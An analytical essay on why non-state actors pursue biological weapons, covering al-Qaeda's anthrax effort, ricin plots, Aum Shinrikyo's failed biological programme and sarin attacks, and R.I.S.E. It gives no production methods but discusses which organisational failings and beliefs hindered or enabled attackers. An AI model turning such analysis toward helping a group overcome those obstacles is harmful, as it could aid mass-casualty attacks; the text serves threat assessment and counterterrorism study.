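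The seventh type is the idiosyncratic perpetrator, who usually acts alone and has a personal or professional grudge, a delusional mental illness, or both. The article finds such motives in roughly 17% of the biological incidents in START's event database and 23% of the biological perpetrators in a related database of individuals. It gives this type no general rating because the motives vary so much, but notes that these perpetrators most often attack particular individuals.

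Most of the lone perpetrators in Binder's data had private, criminal motives. Of the 178 people with criminal motives, 136 acted alone, compared with 27 of the roughly 335 people with a known ideology. The openness of American courts may exaggerate this contrast, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that the lone ideologue is the typical case. Twelve people in the database each carried out a CBRN plot that killed at least five people, with 203 deaths in all. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

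### Al-Qaeda's reasons

Al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons even though it had political aims and needed to keep its followers. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) traces its efforts to acquire unconventional weapons to the 1990s. Its leaders saw acquiring them as a religious duty and a way to offset the far greater strength of their Western enemies. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, personally oversaw the nuclear and biological work. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, described the programme as methodical, professional and highly compartmentalised.

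On 8 November 2001, as the United States fought al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, Osama bin Laden told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that al-Qaeda might respond in kind if the United States used chemical or nuclear weapons against it. "We have the weapons as deterrent," he said, according to Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026). He did not mention biological weapons. Before the September 11 attacks, he had told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material for a nuclear bomb, a claim Bergen considers almost certainly false.

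The 2001 statement is poor evidence that al-Qaeda had any such weapons, because a deterrent works only if the enemy hears about it, and a convincing bluff can deter as well as a real weapon. It is slightly better evidence of motive, since it describes weapons held in reserve against a stronger enemy. But bin Laden had just ordered the September 11 attacks, which gives little reason to believe he would have waited for the Americans to strike first.

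In May 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a militant Saudi cleric, issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. The fatwa came too late to explain why al-Qaeda began its programme in Afghanistan, which the 2001 invasion had already disrupted. It probably mattered more to sympathisers who doubted that such killing was lawful. But if a disease could spread to Muslims, a ruling about American civilians would not have settled the jihadists' own argument over Muslim deaths.

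### How the programme ended

According to Harmouch, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army captain trained in the United States, set up a laboratory and obtained strains of anthrax before the American invasion cut their work short. Even if that is right, al-Qaeda had a pathogen but no usable weapon. Sufaat later told senior leaders that the work had succeeded, and tried to restart it in Southeast Asia.

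Harmouch and Bergen disagree about why no attack followed. Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability, but that the United States and its allies stopped it by breaking up laboratories and plots and killing or capturing its leaders and specialists. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, gives most of the credit to American intelligence, particularly the CIA and the National Security Agency. He had good access to the evidence, but also an obvious interest in that conclusion.

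Bergen puts more weight on the difficulty of building such weapons. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and once ruled more people than live in New York City, yet it never built an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction. Its failure is a serious objection to the idea that al-Qaeda would have succeeded if left alone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Islamic State was also under attack and focused on chemical rather than biological weapons.

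The two explanations can reinforce each other. *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares the two organisations, proposes that use depends on access to material, technical ability and leaders who want the weapons. Military pressure matters more if skilled people are scarce, because each arrest sets the programme back further. But nobody can know what the Afghan laboratory would have achieved with another five years.

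### Has al-Qaeda's interest returned?

Harmouch argues that the ambition is as strong as ever. In a book al-Qaeda published in 2022, its late deputy leader, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, wrote that jihadists must strive to possess weapons of mass destruction and that using them would be just retribution for Western crimes. Saif al-Adel, now the organisation's de facto leader, wrote in a book published in 2023 that such weapons were the only way to deter its enemies. He considered possession essential but made use depend on what the enemy did, much as bin Laden had in 2001. In June 2025 a senior figure in the Yemeni branch said that preparations continued for an attack on the United States larger than the 11 September attacks, but he is not quoted as saying it would be biological.

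These statements are good evidence of interest, the first of the four stages, but weaker evidence of pursuit, because al-Qaeda gains from frightening its enemies even without a laboratory. Harmouch also points to new sanctuaries, including up to eight training camps that the United Nations reported in Afghanistan in 2024. Such sanctuaries could hide weapons research, but their existence is not evidence of a biological weapons programme.

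In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said that intelligence collection in Afghanistan had "definitely degraded" since American troops left. If so, the lack of any known new biological weapons programme is less reassuring than it would have been in 2010.

### Later plots and what courts have decided

Several later plots involved the toxin ricin. A militant linked to al-Qaeda tried to produce it in Britain in 2003, according to CTC Sentinel. A Tunisian man in Cologne, whom German authorities identified as an Islamic State supporter, tried to do the same in 2018. Neither used it in an attack.

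Some plotters changed weapons. Binder describes a couple in Britain who first planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and returned to chemicals before the police stopped it. These plotters seem to have cared more about carrying out an attack than about which weapon they used.

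The allegations in the Gujarat case are still unproven. Police in the Indian state arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged all three with an Islamic State-linked conspiracy to poison people in public places, according to *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (News On AIR, 2026), a report by India's state broadcaster. The agency says that foreign handlers guided the men and that the men also tried to recruit vulnerable young people.

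In August 2026 a special court refused the doctor bail, according to a report in the Gujarati press by Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*. The prosecutor said that the doctor had met a handler online in 2025, sworn allegiance on video, set up a laboratory at home and planned mass killing in large cities. The judge held that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is, and that the home laboratory and an unlicensed pistol were evidence of malicious intent. He also cited the strict bail rules in India's anti-terrorism law. The ruling decided only whether the doctor should stay in custody, and did not establish that he had made the toxin or could have carried out a mass poisoning.

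## What did Aum Shinrikyo want, and why did its biological programme fail?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader willing to kill large numbers of strangers, and it repeatedly attacked with biological agents between 1990 and 1993. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, counted it as the only group that had tried to acquire and use such agents to kill on a large scale. Yet nobody appears to have fallen ill from those attacks, and the cult's mass casualties came from sarin, a chemical weapon.

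Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and six co-authors interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult. The second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added new insider accounts. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) that the Japanese authorities had cared more about the chemical weapons, because those had hurt people, and that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological ones. So the best evidence is what convicted people, some of them awaiting execution, remembered fifteen years or more after the events. They had an obvious reason to blame their leader, though less reason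 to invent stories about their own mistakes.

### A religion for a doomed world

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine who ran a yoga school in Tokyo. He spent several years in Agonshu, one of Japan's newer religions, before founding his own group in 1984 (Shimazono, *In the Wake of Aum*, 1995). Shimazono describes a faith that was built on severe ascetic practice and promised enlightenment to people who renounced the world. Asahara added Christian apocalyptic writing and science fiction to its Buddhist and Hindu teachings. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels were among the influences (The Strategist, *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, 2018).

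Aum's recruits included top students in scientific and technical subjects. *Terror in Japan* attributes the group's appeal to the mood of the late 1980s, when many idealistic young people felt isolated in a rich society and frustrated by their parents' faith in progress. New religions offered them meaning and company. The prospect of doom itself attracted some of them. Shinichi Hosoi, a former member, told the novelist Haruki Murakami that he had been happy to read in Aum's books that the world was evil, because he had always thought it "might as well be destroyed" (reprinted in Cultic Studies Review, 2002).

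Estimates of the cult's size vary with the countries they cover. Bleek gives about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, while EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* puts the peak at around 50,000, mostly in Japan and Russia. Bleek finds that only roughly a dozen members, all from Asahara's inner circle, carried out the murders and attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing what the facilities were for.

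Asahara's prophecy changed as the group grew. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive it. Finally he decided that the cult should cause it.

### The first killings

Aum's violence began after a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual exercise in late 1988. Asahara feared attention from the authorities and had the body burned in secret. An article in Fair Observer says news of the death would have helped the campaigns against Aum and endangered its legal status as a religion. Early the next year Shuji Taguchi, a disciple who had helped with the cover-up, said he would go to the police, and other members killed him on Asahara's orders. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. The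 police did not link those three deaths to Aum until 1995.

Asahara justified the killings with a doctrine he called *poa*, a word from Tibetan Buddhism for guiding a dying person's consciousness towards a better rebirth. In his version, a spiritually advanced person could kill somebody for the victim's own good, by ending a life that would otherwise accumulate bad karma. According to Fair Observer, Aum formulated the doctrine to explain the accidental death and the murder that followed it. The cult therefore first murdered to silence a witness, and the religious justification came later. The doctrine had no obvious limit, since it could justify killing people who had never heard of Aum.

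The murders also tied the inner circle together. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier to commit and made leaving harder, because everyone involved could go to prison. Tucker expected plans for indiscriminate killing to cause dissent and defections, which usually restrain a violent group. But by 1990 Aum's leaders had killed a man who wanted to leave, and the others knew it.

### The election and what came after

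In February 1990 Aum put up 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament and spent millions of dollars on the campaign. Asahara was apparently sure that all 25 would win. They received a token number of votes and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*, became something of a national joke. Bleek thinks this defeat led Aum to shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it.

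The timing supports him. In March and April the cult set up biological laboratories and carried out its first attacks, which the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes as an attempt to punish voters for rejecting Aum. But the election cannot be the whole explanation, because Asahara had already asked his disciples which poison was the most potent while planning the lawyer's murder in 1989. The defeat better explains why he went from targeting individual enemies to targeting the public.

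In 1990 Aum members released what they believed to be a toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. The releases had no apparent effect, and the police did not notice them. That autumn the police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently, without realising that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The arrests led the cult's leadership to expect a raid, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

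The cult resumed its biological programme in 1992. Bleek finds no outside event to explain the timing and attributes it to Asahara's whims. That October, members visited Congo hoping to acquire the Ebola virus, which is contagious, but there is no sign that they succeeded. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, first over the residential neighbourhood around one of its own buildings and later elsewhere in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and some birds and pets died, though possibly from another cause. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult then went back to the toxin, used it against individuals and a subway station, and failed again.

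Asahara concluded from all this that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism so that groups like his would waste their time on it and neglect weapons that worked. Bleek doubts that the US government had such a plan.

### Matsumoto, Tokyo and the trials

Aum worked on both chemical and biological weapons, and came to rely on the chemical ones after the biological ones failed. It began making sarin in 1993. Asahara mentioned sarin in sermons, and the cult wrote songs treating it as sacred. At the launch of the 2011 report, Danzig said that someone with the right training could follow existing instructions in chemistry, whereas biology depended more on practical experience. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) therefore calls chemical weapons the more accessible option for terrorists.

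The cult carried out its first large sarin attack in June 1994 in Matsumoto, where three judges were due to rule in a case against it. Members released the gas around the judges' homes. All three judges survived, but other residents died and hundreds were injured. The police again failed to connect the attack with Aum.

By March 1995 the cult's leaders knew the police were preparing to raid its premises. On 20 March members released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, although relatively few had serious injuries. The police raided Aum's compounds two days later and arrested Asahara in May.

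The trials took more than a decade. Japanese courts sentenced 13 members to death, including Asahara in 2004. Japan hanged him and six others on 6 July 2018 and the remaining six later that month. Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological programme, was among the first seven, so no one can question him further.

### Why the death tolls differ

Published accounts give seven or eight deaths for Matsumoto and 12, 13 or 14 for Tokyo, mainly because some victims died long after the attacks. Seven people died in Matsumoto soon after the release. The eighth, Sumiko Kono, fell into a coma and died in 2008, fourteen years later. The police had at first suspected her husband of causing the disaster.

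For many years the usual death toll for the Tokyo attack was 12, the figure in Rosenau's article. The authorities later recognised another victim, so The Strategist gave 13 in 2018. A woman whom the gas had left severely disabled died in 2020, and recent accounts that include her give 14. Together the two attacks killed 19 people by the oldest count and 22 by the newest. Injury figures are less precise, since "more than 5,000" includes everyone who went to hospital, even those with mild symptoms.

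### What did the leaders want?

Most short accounts answer that Aum wanted to start the apocalypse. Asahara did preach this, but the attacks suggest a messier set of motives.

| Date | Targets | What had just happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1990 | Parliament, palace, airport, US naval bases, a rival religion | Election defeat | None known |
| 1993 | Tokyo neighbourhoods, individuals, a subway station | Nothing that researchers have identified | None known |
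| June 1994 | Three judges in Matsumoto | A court case against the cult | 8 |
| March 1995 | Tokyo subway | News of coming police raids | 14 |

Three of the four rows in the table describe attacks that followed a setback or a threat rather than a religious timetable, which suggests that prophecy alone did not drive the cult. The 1993 attacks fit the prophecy best because they had no obvious practical purpose, but their purpose is also the hardest to establish. Bleek mentions suggestions that the anthrax release was only a trial run, or that somebody inside the cult sabotaged it.

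Both of Aum's deadliest attacks fit the aim of protecting it from the law. The judges could have ruled against the cult, and the police could have closed it down. A criminal gang with no religious beliefs might attack judges for the same reason. It would be less likely to gas commuters, which was a poor way to stop a police investigation and led police to raid the cult in force within two days. But Aum had escaped punishment for its worst crimes, including several murders and an earlier nerve gas attack, and Bleek thinks this had emboldened Asahara.

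Revenge explains many of the targets, since the voters, the lawyer, the judges and the rival religion had all opposed Aum or competed with it. There is also good evidence that Aum wanted power. Before the worst violence, the cult ran for parliament and tried to place members in large companies, the government and the armed forces. *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)* reports that, following the election, the cult's leaders expected the chosen survivors to guide the world after Armageddon. Armageddon would thus have given Asahara the authority that the voters had refused him.

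Asahara may also have wanted to protect his standing with his followers, though this motive is harder to document. He had staked his reputation on an election victory and a coming war, so he stood to gain if the war arrived. The cult's withdrawal from society after 1990 also strengthened its hierarchy and the power of its leaders. The motive is only an inference from his situation, because Asahara never gave a coherent account of his reasons in court, and the members who described them were defending themselves.

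It is not certain how many people the cult wanted to kill. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* raises the possibility that it hoped to shock large numbers of people without necessarily killing them, which would make Aum similar to the terrorists Jenkins describes, who want an audience. That is plausible for the subway attack, if the aim was to confuse the police. It fits the biological attacks less well, because Aum carried them out secretly, over wide areas, with what it hoped was a deadly agent, and claimed credit for none of them. According to The Strategist, the cult wanted a far greater catastrophe in Tokyo than it achieved.

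Prophecy and *poa* probably made mass killing acceptable to the inner circle, while the cult chose when and whom to attack mostly in response to grievances and legal danger. If so, it responded more to ordinary pressures than its reputation suggests. In 1990, for example, its leaders dismantled their weapons facilities because they feared a police raid.

### Did they expect to live through it?

The leaders expected the cult to survive. From the late 1980s Asahara taught that only his followers would live through the apocalypse, and after the election Aum began building communes and nuclear bunkers for them. Aum taught members that they would escape the old world and have a future in the new one, which sets it apart from cults whose members have killed themselves together. However, *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* doubts that a readiness for mass suicide indicates much about readiness to kill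 outsiders.

Still, the belief concerned Armageddon in general, which Asahara often pictured as a world war. It isn't evidence that anyone had worked out how members would survive a disease released by the cult itself. The agents Aum actually used posed a limited risk to members, because neither the toxin nor anthrax is contagious. Ebola, which is contagious, would have put them at greater risk. The trip to Congo suggests that contagion did not deter the leaders, or that they had not thought very hard about it.

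The cult's conduct suggests carelessness. It released what it believed was anthrax around one of its own buildings, and several members accidentally inhaled some. They were unharmed only because the material was harmless. Their belief that they were the chosen survivors may have made such risks easier to accept. Some of those involved may also have privately doubted that the weapon worked.

### Why the biological programme failed

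Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for the failure is that Aum never had a dangerous agent. Of the four stages from interest to use, the cult skipped possession, going straight from pursuit to attempted use. It did this repeatedly over more than three years, despite having millions of dollars to spend, and its organisation largely explains why.

The fullest recent account is Marshall and Juelich's 2026 article in *War on the Rocks*, which draws throughout on the interviews by Danzig and his colleagues. Vladimir Ovchinsky summarised the article in Russian for the newspaper *Zavtra*. Marshall and Juelich write that officials and security specialists often tell them that Aum had experts in biology and failed anyway. They reply that "expertise in biology" is not a single skill. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and left a doctorate on viruses unfinished, while the cult worked mainly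 on agents other than viruses. He also gave important tasks to members with no biological training.

Rank in Aum depended on devotion and closeness to Asahara, and higher-ranking members settled technical questions. Marshall and Juelich argue that this hierarchy gave power over those questions to people who could not judge them. Asahara was the extreme case, since he had no scientific training but chose the weapons, set the timetable and restarted the programme when he felt like it. A subordinate who told him that a project was hopeless would have been contradicting a man whom he regarded as enlightened and who had by then ordered several murders.

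Secrecy made this worse. Only a few members could know what the work was for, so the cult couldn't draw freely on the scientists it had recruited or consult outsiders. Fear of discovery also interrupted the work, most obviously when the leaders dismantled everything in 1990. Any illegal weapons programme has this difficulty to some degree, but in Aum's case secrecy also hid mistakes from the people best placed to notice them.

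The leaders were also in a hurry. The first attacks came within about two months of the election, which was barely enough time to set up a laboratory, let alone test whether its products worked. Later, when buying a piece of equipment would have meant waiting two months, Asahara told members to make their own. His personal doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, recalled that the homemade version broke down repeatedly.

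The most damaging problem was that nobody seems to have reviewed the results honestly. The cult's own tests in 1990 had shown no effect, and members accidentally exposed to the material stayed well, but the cult went ahead with the attacks anyway. When they failed, it sometimes changed its approach, but apparently without first finding out what had gone wrong. Marshall and Juelich add that rivalry between members distorted their incentives, so projects went into use without reliable checks. Someone competing for the leader's favour gains more by announcing a weapon than by reporting that it doesn't work.

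Rosenau argues more broadly that a paranoid, violent and fantasy-prone group is a bad setting for sound scientific judgement. The cult's other projects support him. Bleek describes members fascinated by guns that would turn human bodies into atoms and by mirrors miles across that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Several visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to look for an earthquake machine. The cult also bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Taking all these ideas seriously at once would have made it hard for the cult to concentrate on any of them.

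The main problem with the organisational explanation is that Aum also made sarin. The chemical programme had the same leader, wealth and need for secrecy, and it killed people. Biological weapons may be harder to make, so that a badly run group could produce chemical weapons but not biological ones. Aum may also have happened to have more suitable chemists than biologists. Both explanations are probably true, but we cannot separate their effects from this case alone, because the two programmes differed in both the type of weapon and the people running them. The comparison does rule out the idea that Aum was too disorganised to build either kind of weapon.

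Like Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda recruited an expert but still lacked the skills it needed. It had hoped that hiring a specialist would be a quick and cheap way to start a programme. But Marshall and Juelich report that the microbiologist it found, Rauf Ahmed, complained of too little money, staff and time, and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself.

### The dispute over the lesson

Rosenau concluded that biological weapons capable of mass casualties are much harder to make than many people had claimed. If a rich, determined group with years to work could not make them, most others would do worse. Bergen draws the same lesson from Aum. After the September 11 attacks, Dick Cheney, the American vice president, was so worried that he travelled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen suggests that if officials had known more about earlier attempts, they might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda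 could mount a large-scale attack.

Bleek accepts part of this. He calls Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause it. This makes it hard to believe, at least for biological weapons, The Strategist's claim that the cult could have killed tens of thousands with perhaps only a little more time or luck. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more competent. He also stresses that failure did not deter Aum, which moved on to another weapon and killed people with it. On his reading, a failed attack may be an early warning of a more successful one.

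Marshall and Juelich go further, arguing that analysts can no longer treat the past failures of well-funded groups as evidence that such groups will fail again. Part of their case concerns AI, but the argument about organisation does not depend on it. If Aum failed because of its own hierarchy, secrecy and rivalries, its failure is weak evidence about whether a group that is run differently would fail.

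How much the case should count depends on how many trials it represents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-funded programme has either a 50% chance of success or a 5% chance, and that nobody knows which. One failed programme would be nearly twice as likely if the lower figure were right:

0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

That would be a modest reason to favour the lower figure. Ten independent failures would be far stronger evidence:

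(0.95 / 0.50)^10 ≈ 613

The ten failures on Tucker's list are much closer to one independent trial than to ten. They happened under the same leader and chief scientist, in a group that habitually ignored bad results, and in most or all of them the material was probably harmless from the start.

Marshall and Juelich are right that the evidence is weak, but it is still useful because many of Aum's faults are not unique to it. Any group planning mass murder has to keep secrets and is likely to recruit for loyalty, and members of a group led by a prophet will have trouble telling him he is wrong. For these reasons, the groups most likely to want a mass-scale attack may be among the worst at preparing one. Rosenau suspected this was true of cults, though he had evidence from only one.

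### What one group can show about motive

Aum proves that a non-state group can want to kill large numbers of strangers with disease and spend years trying to do it, which many specialists doubted before 1995. We can infer almost nothing from this one case about how common such groups are. If they arise at random and at a steady rate, observing one in fifty years gives a 95% confidence interval for that rate of one in about 2,000 years to one in nine years.

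Aum's case also does not show that apocalyptic belief leads to mass killing. Thousands of people in Japan heard Asahara's prophecies, but about a dozen took part in the attacks, or roughly one Japanese member in 800. Even within Aum, anyone who used belief in a coming Armageddon to identify dangerous people would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

The history of the cult is more informative than its creed. In 1985 Asahara wanted to prevent the apocalypse, but by 1990 he was trying to cause it. In between came an accident, a cover-up, four murders and a public humiliation. An assessment of Aum's intentions made in its first years would probably have been correct at the time but no longer useful by 1990. The wish to kill on a large scale can grow that quickly out of smaller crimes, so, as Bleek argues, those crimes are worth investigating for what they may lead to. The Japanese police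 had several chances to do so, including after the lawyer and his family disappeared in 1989, after the fraudulent land purchase in 1990 and when they collected samples in 1993.

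## Does the risk of destroying themselves hold attackers back?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders taught that their followers would survive a coming catastrophe, and they were careless with material they believed could kill them. Most violent groups have no such assurance of survival. According to Tucker, groups with political agendas have avoided indiscriminate attacks partly because they could kill supporters along with enemies.

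A mass-scale biological attack could kill the attackers or the people they claim to fight for, or destroy the society they hope to rule or reform. These risks are worth separating because a person can be indifferent to one and care a great deal about the others.

Any dangerous agent can kill the person who handles it, but the deaths of supporters and the collapse of a society are mainly risks of contagious agents. A non-contagious agent harms only the people it reaches directly, though these may include supporters who happen to be nearby. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attackers have lost all influence over it, and the spread that would kill more of their enemies also makes it more likely to reach their own side.

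Attackers who are willing to die can still fear for their own group. In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres points out that suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots give up their lives so that their group will survive. Someone who would die for a group has an especially strong reason not to infect it. The many suicide attacks in recent decades are therefore poor evidence that many people would release a contagious disease.

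### A worked example

The logic of restraint is simple. Attackers hold back when the loss they expect on their own side is greater than the value they place on the harm to others. To find the expected loss, multiply the cost of each possible loss by how likely the attackers think it is, then add the results:

Expected loss = (chance of own deaths × cost) + (chance of supporters' deaths × cost) + (chance of social collapse × cost)

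A hypothetical nationalist group values harm to its enemies at 20 points. Its members count their own deaths as a loss of 10 points, the deaths of many supporters as a loss of 100 and the collapse of their society as a loss of 200. They believe the chances of these losses are 50%, 30% and 10%, respectively. These invented numbers describe what the group believes and wants, not how any real disease behaves.

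0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 55

The expected loss of 55 is well above the harm's value of 20, so the group holds back. The table varies the group's beliefs or values but keeps the value of the harm at 20.

| What the group believes | Own deaths | Supporters' deaths | Social collapse | Expected loss | Held back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease could reach anyone | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | Yes |
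| The disease could reach anyone, but dying for the cause is no loss | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| The disease cannot pass from person to person | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | No |
| God will spare the faithful and replace the old society | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Nobody deserves to survive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The disease will almost certainly stay among the enemy | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | No |

The total expected loss barely changes if the group's members are willing to die, but it falls a great deal if they believe the disease can't spread. This is why the risk of self-destruction is a weak restraint on attacks with anthrax or toxins. In the bottom row, the group thinks the two larger losses are a tenth as likely as in the top row. If the top row is right, the group goes ahead believing its expected loss is 10 when it is actually 55.

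The size of the possible losses can change, as well as their probability. A group that thinks its people are already doomed may feel that it has less to lose. If it counted its supporters' deaths and social collapse as losses of only 20 points each, the expected loss would fall from 55 to 13, and the risk would no longer hold the group back, even though it fully understood the danger. A movement close to defeat may therefore be less cautious than it was when it was stronger.

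"No" in the last column means only that fear for its own side does not stop a group from attacking. The group may still prefer guns, fear retaliation or doubt that it could succeed. Real groups don't make calculations like these, but the example helps separate the beliefs that matter from those that only seem to.

### What attackers may have learned from COVID-19

COVID-19 showed violent groups how far a contagious disease can spread. It caused major outbreaks in virtually every country and infected people of every class, religion and political opinion, although not all at the same rate. The 2022 West Point article that sorted perpetrators into seven kinds of motive considered what each kind was likely to conclude from this. For a group with a local or national cause, the pandemic was a warning that it could not keep such a disease away from its own supporters. A group that wants to transform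 the whole world might instead have noticed that few other weapons could do harm on the scale it has in mind.

The article expected the pandemic to have only a small effect. It rated each type of perpetrator's interest on a five-step scale, from very low to very high, and no rating moved by more than one step. Among the ratings for different agents, only those for contagious agents changed. Ratings rose for apocalyptic groups, environmental extremists and the part of the far right that wants society to collapse. They fell for Islamist extremists, except those who worry less about harming other Muslims. Some of the other types were already rated very low, so their ratings could not fall.

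Most people were never going to attempt a biological attack, so the pandemic can't have deterred many, but it may have encouraged a few who might try. The number of attempts could then stay about the same, or even drop, while the people making them became more dangerous on average.

The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has interviewed a sample of extremists before and after the pandemic. Chemical and biological incidents had not surged by mid-2024, which is consistent with the argument but also with the pandemic not having changed extremists' views.

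Some extremists tried to spread COVID-19, mostly in small, opportunistic ways that made little difference to the course of the pandemic. The virus was already circulating, so their families and supporters were at risk whatever they did. Spreading it added almost nothing to that risk, so the fear of harming their own side gave them little reason to stop. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with a disease that was not already widespread.

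The article also warned analysts against mirror-imaging, or assuming that an enemy sees things the way they do. Most terrorists saw the scale of a pandemic's damage as a reason not to start one, but an official who has watched a pandemic bring down economies may conclude that terrorists must want to start one.

### People who expect to be rescued

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) use the term "cathartic utopianism" for the most common belief that can overcome this restraint. Its followers think the present world is so corrupt that it must be destroyed before a better one can begin. Some expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that every living body will die, but trust that something immortal will remain. Both groups believe that what they value most is safe, and they do not see the end of existing society as a loss.

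Most of these believers are passive and prepare for a day of destruction that they expect God or some other outside force to bring about. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only the activists as dangerous, because activists think they must cause the destruction themselves.

The difference matters because belief in an approaching end is very common. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, which would be more than 90 million adults. In a 2012 poll, 83% of people in Afghanistan and 72% in Iraq expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to appear in their lifetime. Torres sees these believers as a base from which violent apocalyptic movements could grow as the climate worsens. The figures also support what Aum's membership suggested, that the belief alone is a poor warning sign.

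The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) reaches a similar view. It classes only a small fraction of the religious groups it discusses as doomsday movements with hostile beliefs and a potential for violence. Its textbook example is Aum, which combined apocalyptic belief with a charismatic leader fixated on enemies.

Even groups that preach a final battle may still care about their own side. According to Torres, the Islamic State expected to defeat Western forces near the Syrian town of Dabiq, after which part of the victorious army would take Constantinople by supernatural means and Jesus would descend in Damascus. People who fully believed this might leave it to God to decide which Muslims survived an epidemic. But later the same year, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) argued that weapons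 of total destruction would interfere with the Islamic State's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions are plausible, because the organisation ran courts and collected taxes while telling recruits that history was about to end. Its leaders could pursue government and prophecy together until a decision forced them to choose.

*Agential Risks* also quotes the extremism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, who write that apocalyptic groups are not "inhibited by the possibility of offending their political constituents". That may well be true, but a sect that despises public opinion can still want its own members to live.

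Some sects have directed their violence at their own members rather than at outsiders. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected a spacecraft to collect their souls, killed themselves. In Uganda in 2000, a Christian sect killed 778 people after a failed prophecy caused unrest among its members. The leaders of both groups accepted the loss of their followers, although the prospect of such a loss is supposed to be one of the strongest restraints on a violent organisation. Torres finds no notable group that has both been ready for collective suicide and wanted to kill everyone else.

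### R.I.S.E. and the chosen sixteen

Members of R.I.S.E., the Chicago group that wanted to kill most of humanity, also expected to be among the survivors, but their belief was secular. The group began in mid-November 1971. Its leading members, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, were college students influenced by radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s, according to Tucker. A police informant later said that the R, S and E stood for Reconstruction, Society and Extermination, but could not remember what the I stood for.

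The journalist Brendan Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a published case study that describes Schwandner's six-page manifesto. Schwandner began by claiming that mankind was destroying itself and the planet, and wrote that the only way to save the environment was to wipe out the human race except for a select group who would live in harmony with nature. He thought the world would be better with only a few people in it, who agreed about how to solve its problems.

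Schwandner therefore had a constituency, but a tiny one. He planned to recruit people who would each choose a mate of the opposite sex. He reportedly imagined a final group of sixteen members, in eight couples, who would repopulate the Earth, though he had not yet met most of them. He saw everybody else as part of the problem, so in terms of the worked example, the deaths of billions of people counted as a benefit and the only possible loss was the deaths of those sixteen.

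The scheme's weakest point, by its own standards, was that it still needed survivors. If the sixteen had died with everyone else, or if the planet had become uninhabitable, R.I.S.E. would have failed completely. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the related point that a group that wants to repopulate the Earth has a reason to avoid any catastrophe that would leave the planet unable to support life. The self-destruction problem applied to R.I.S.E. as much as to any nationalist movement, but its members believed they had escaped it.

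Recruitment created a more immediate danger. Schwandner had to tell potential recruits what the group was for, and any of them might go to the police. At least one person who knew a good deal about the group became an informant. Tucker records that the attack was called off when somebody discovered the group's material, and that the two leaders then fled to Cuba.

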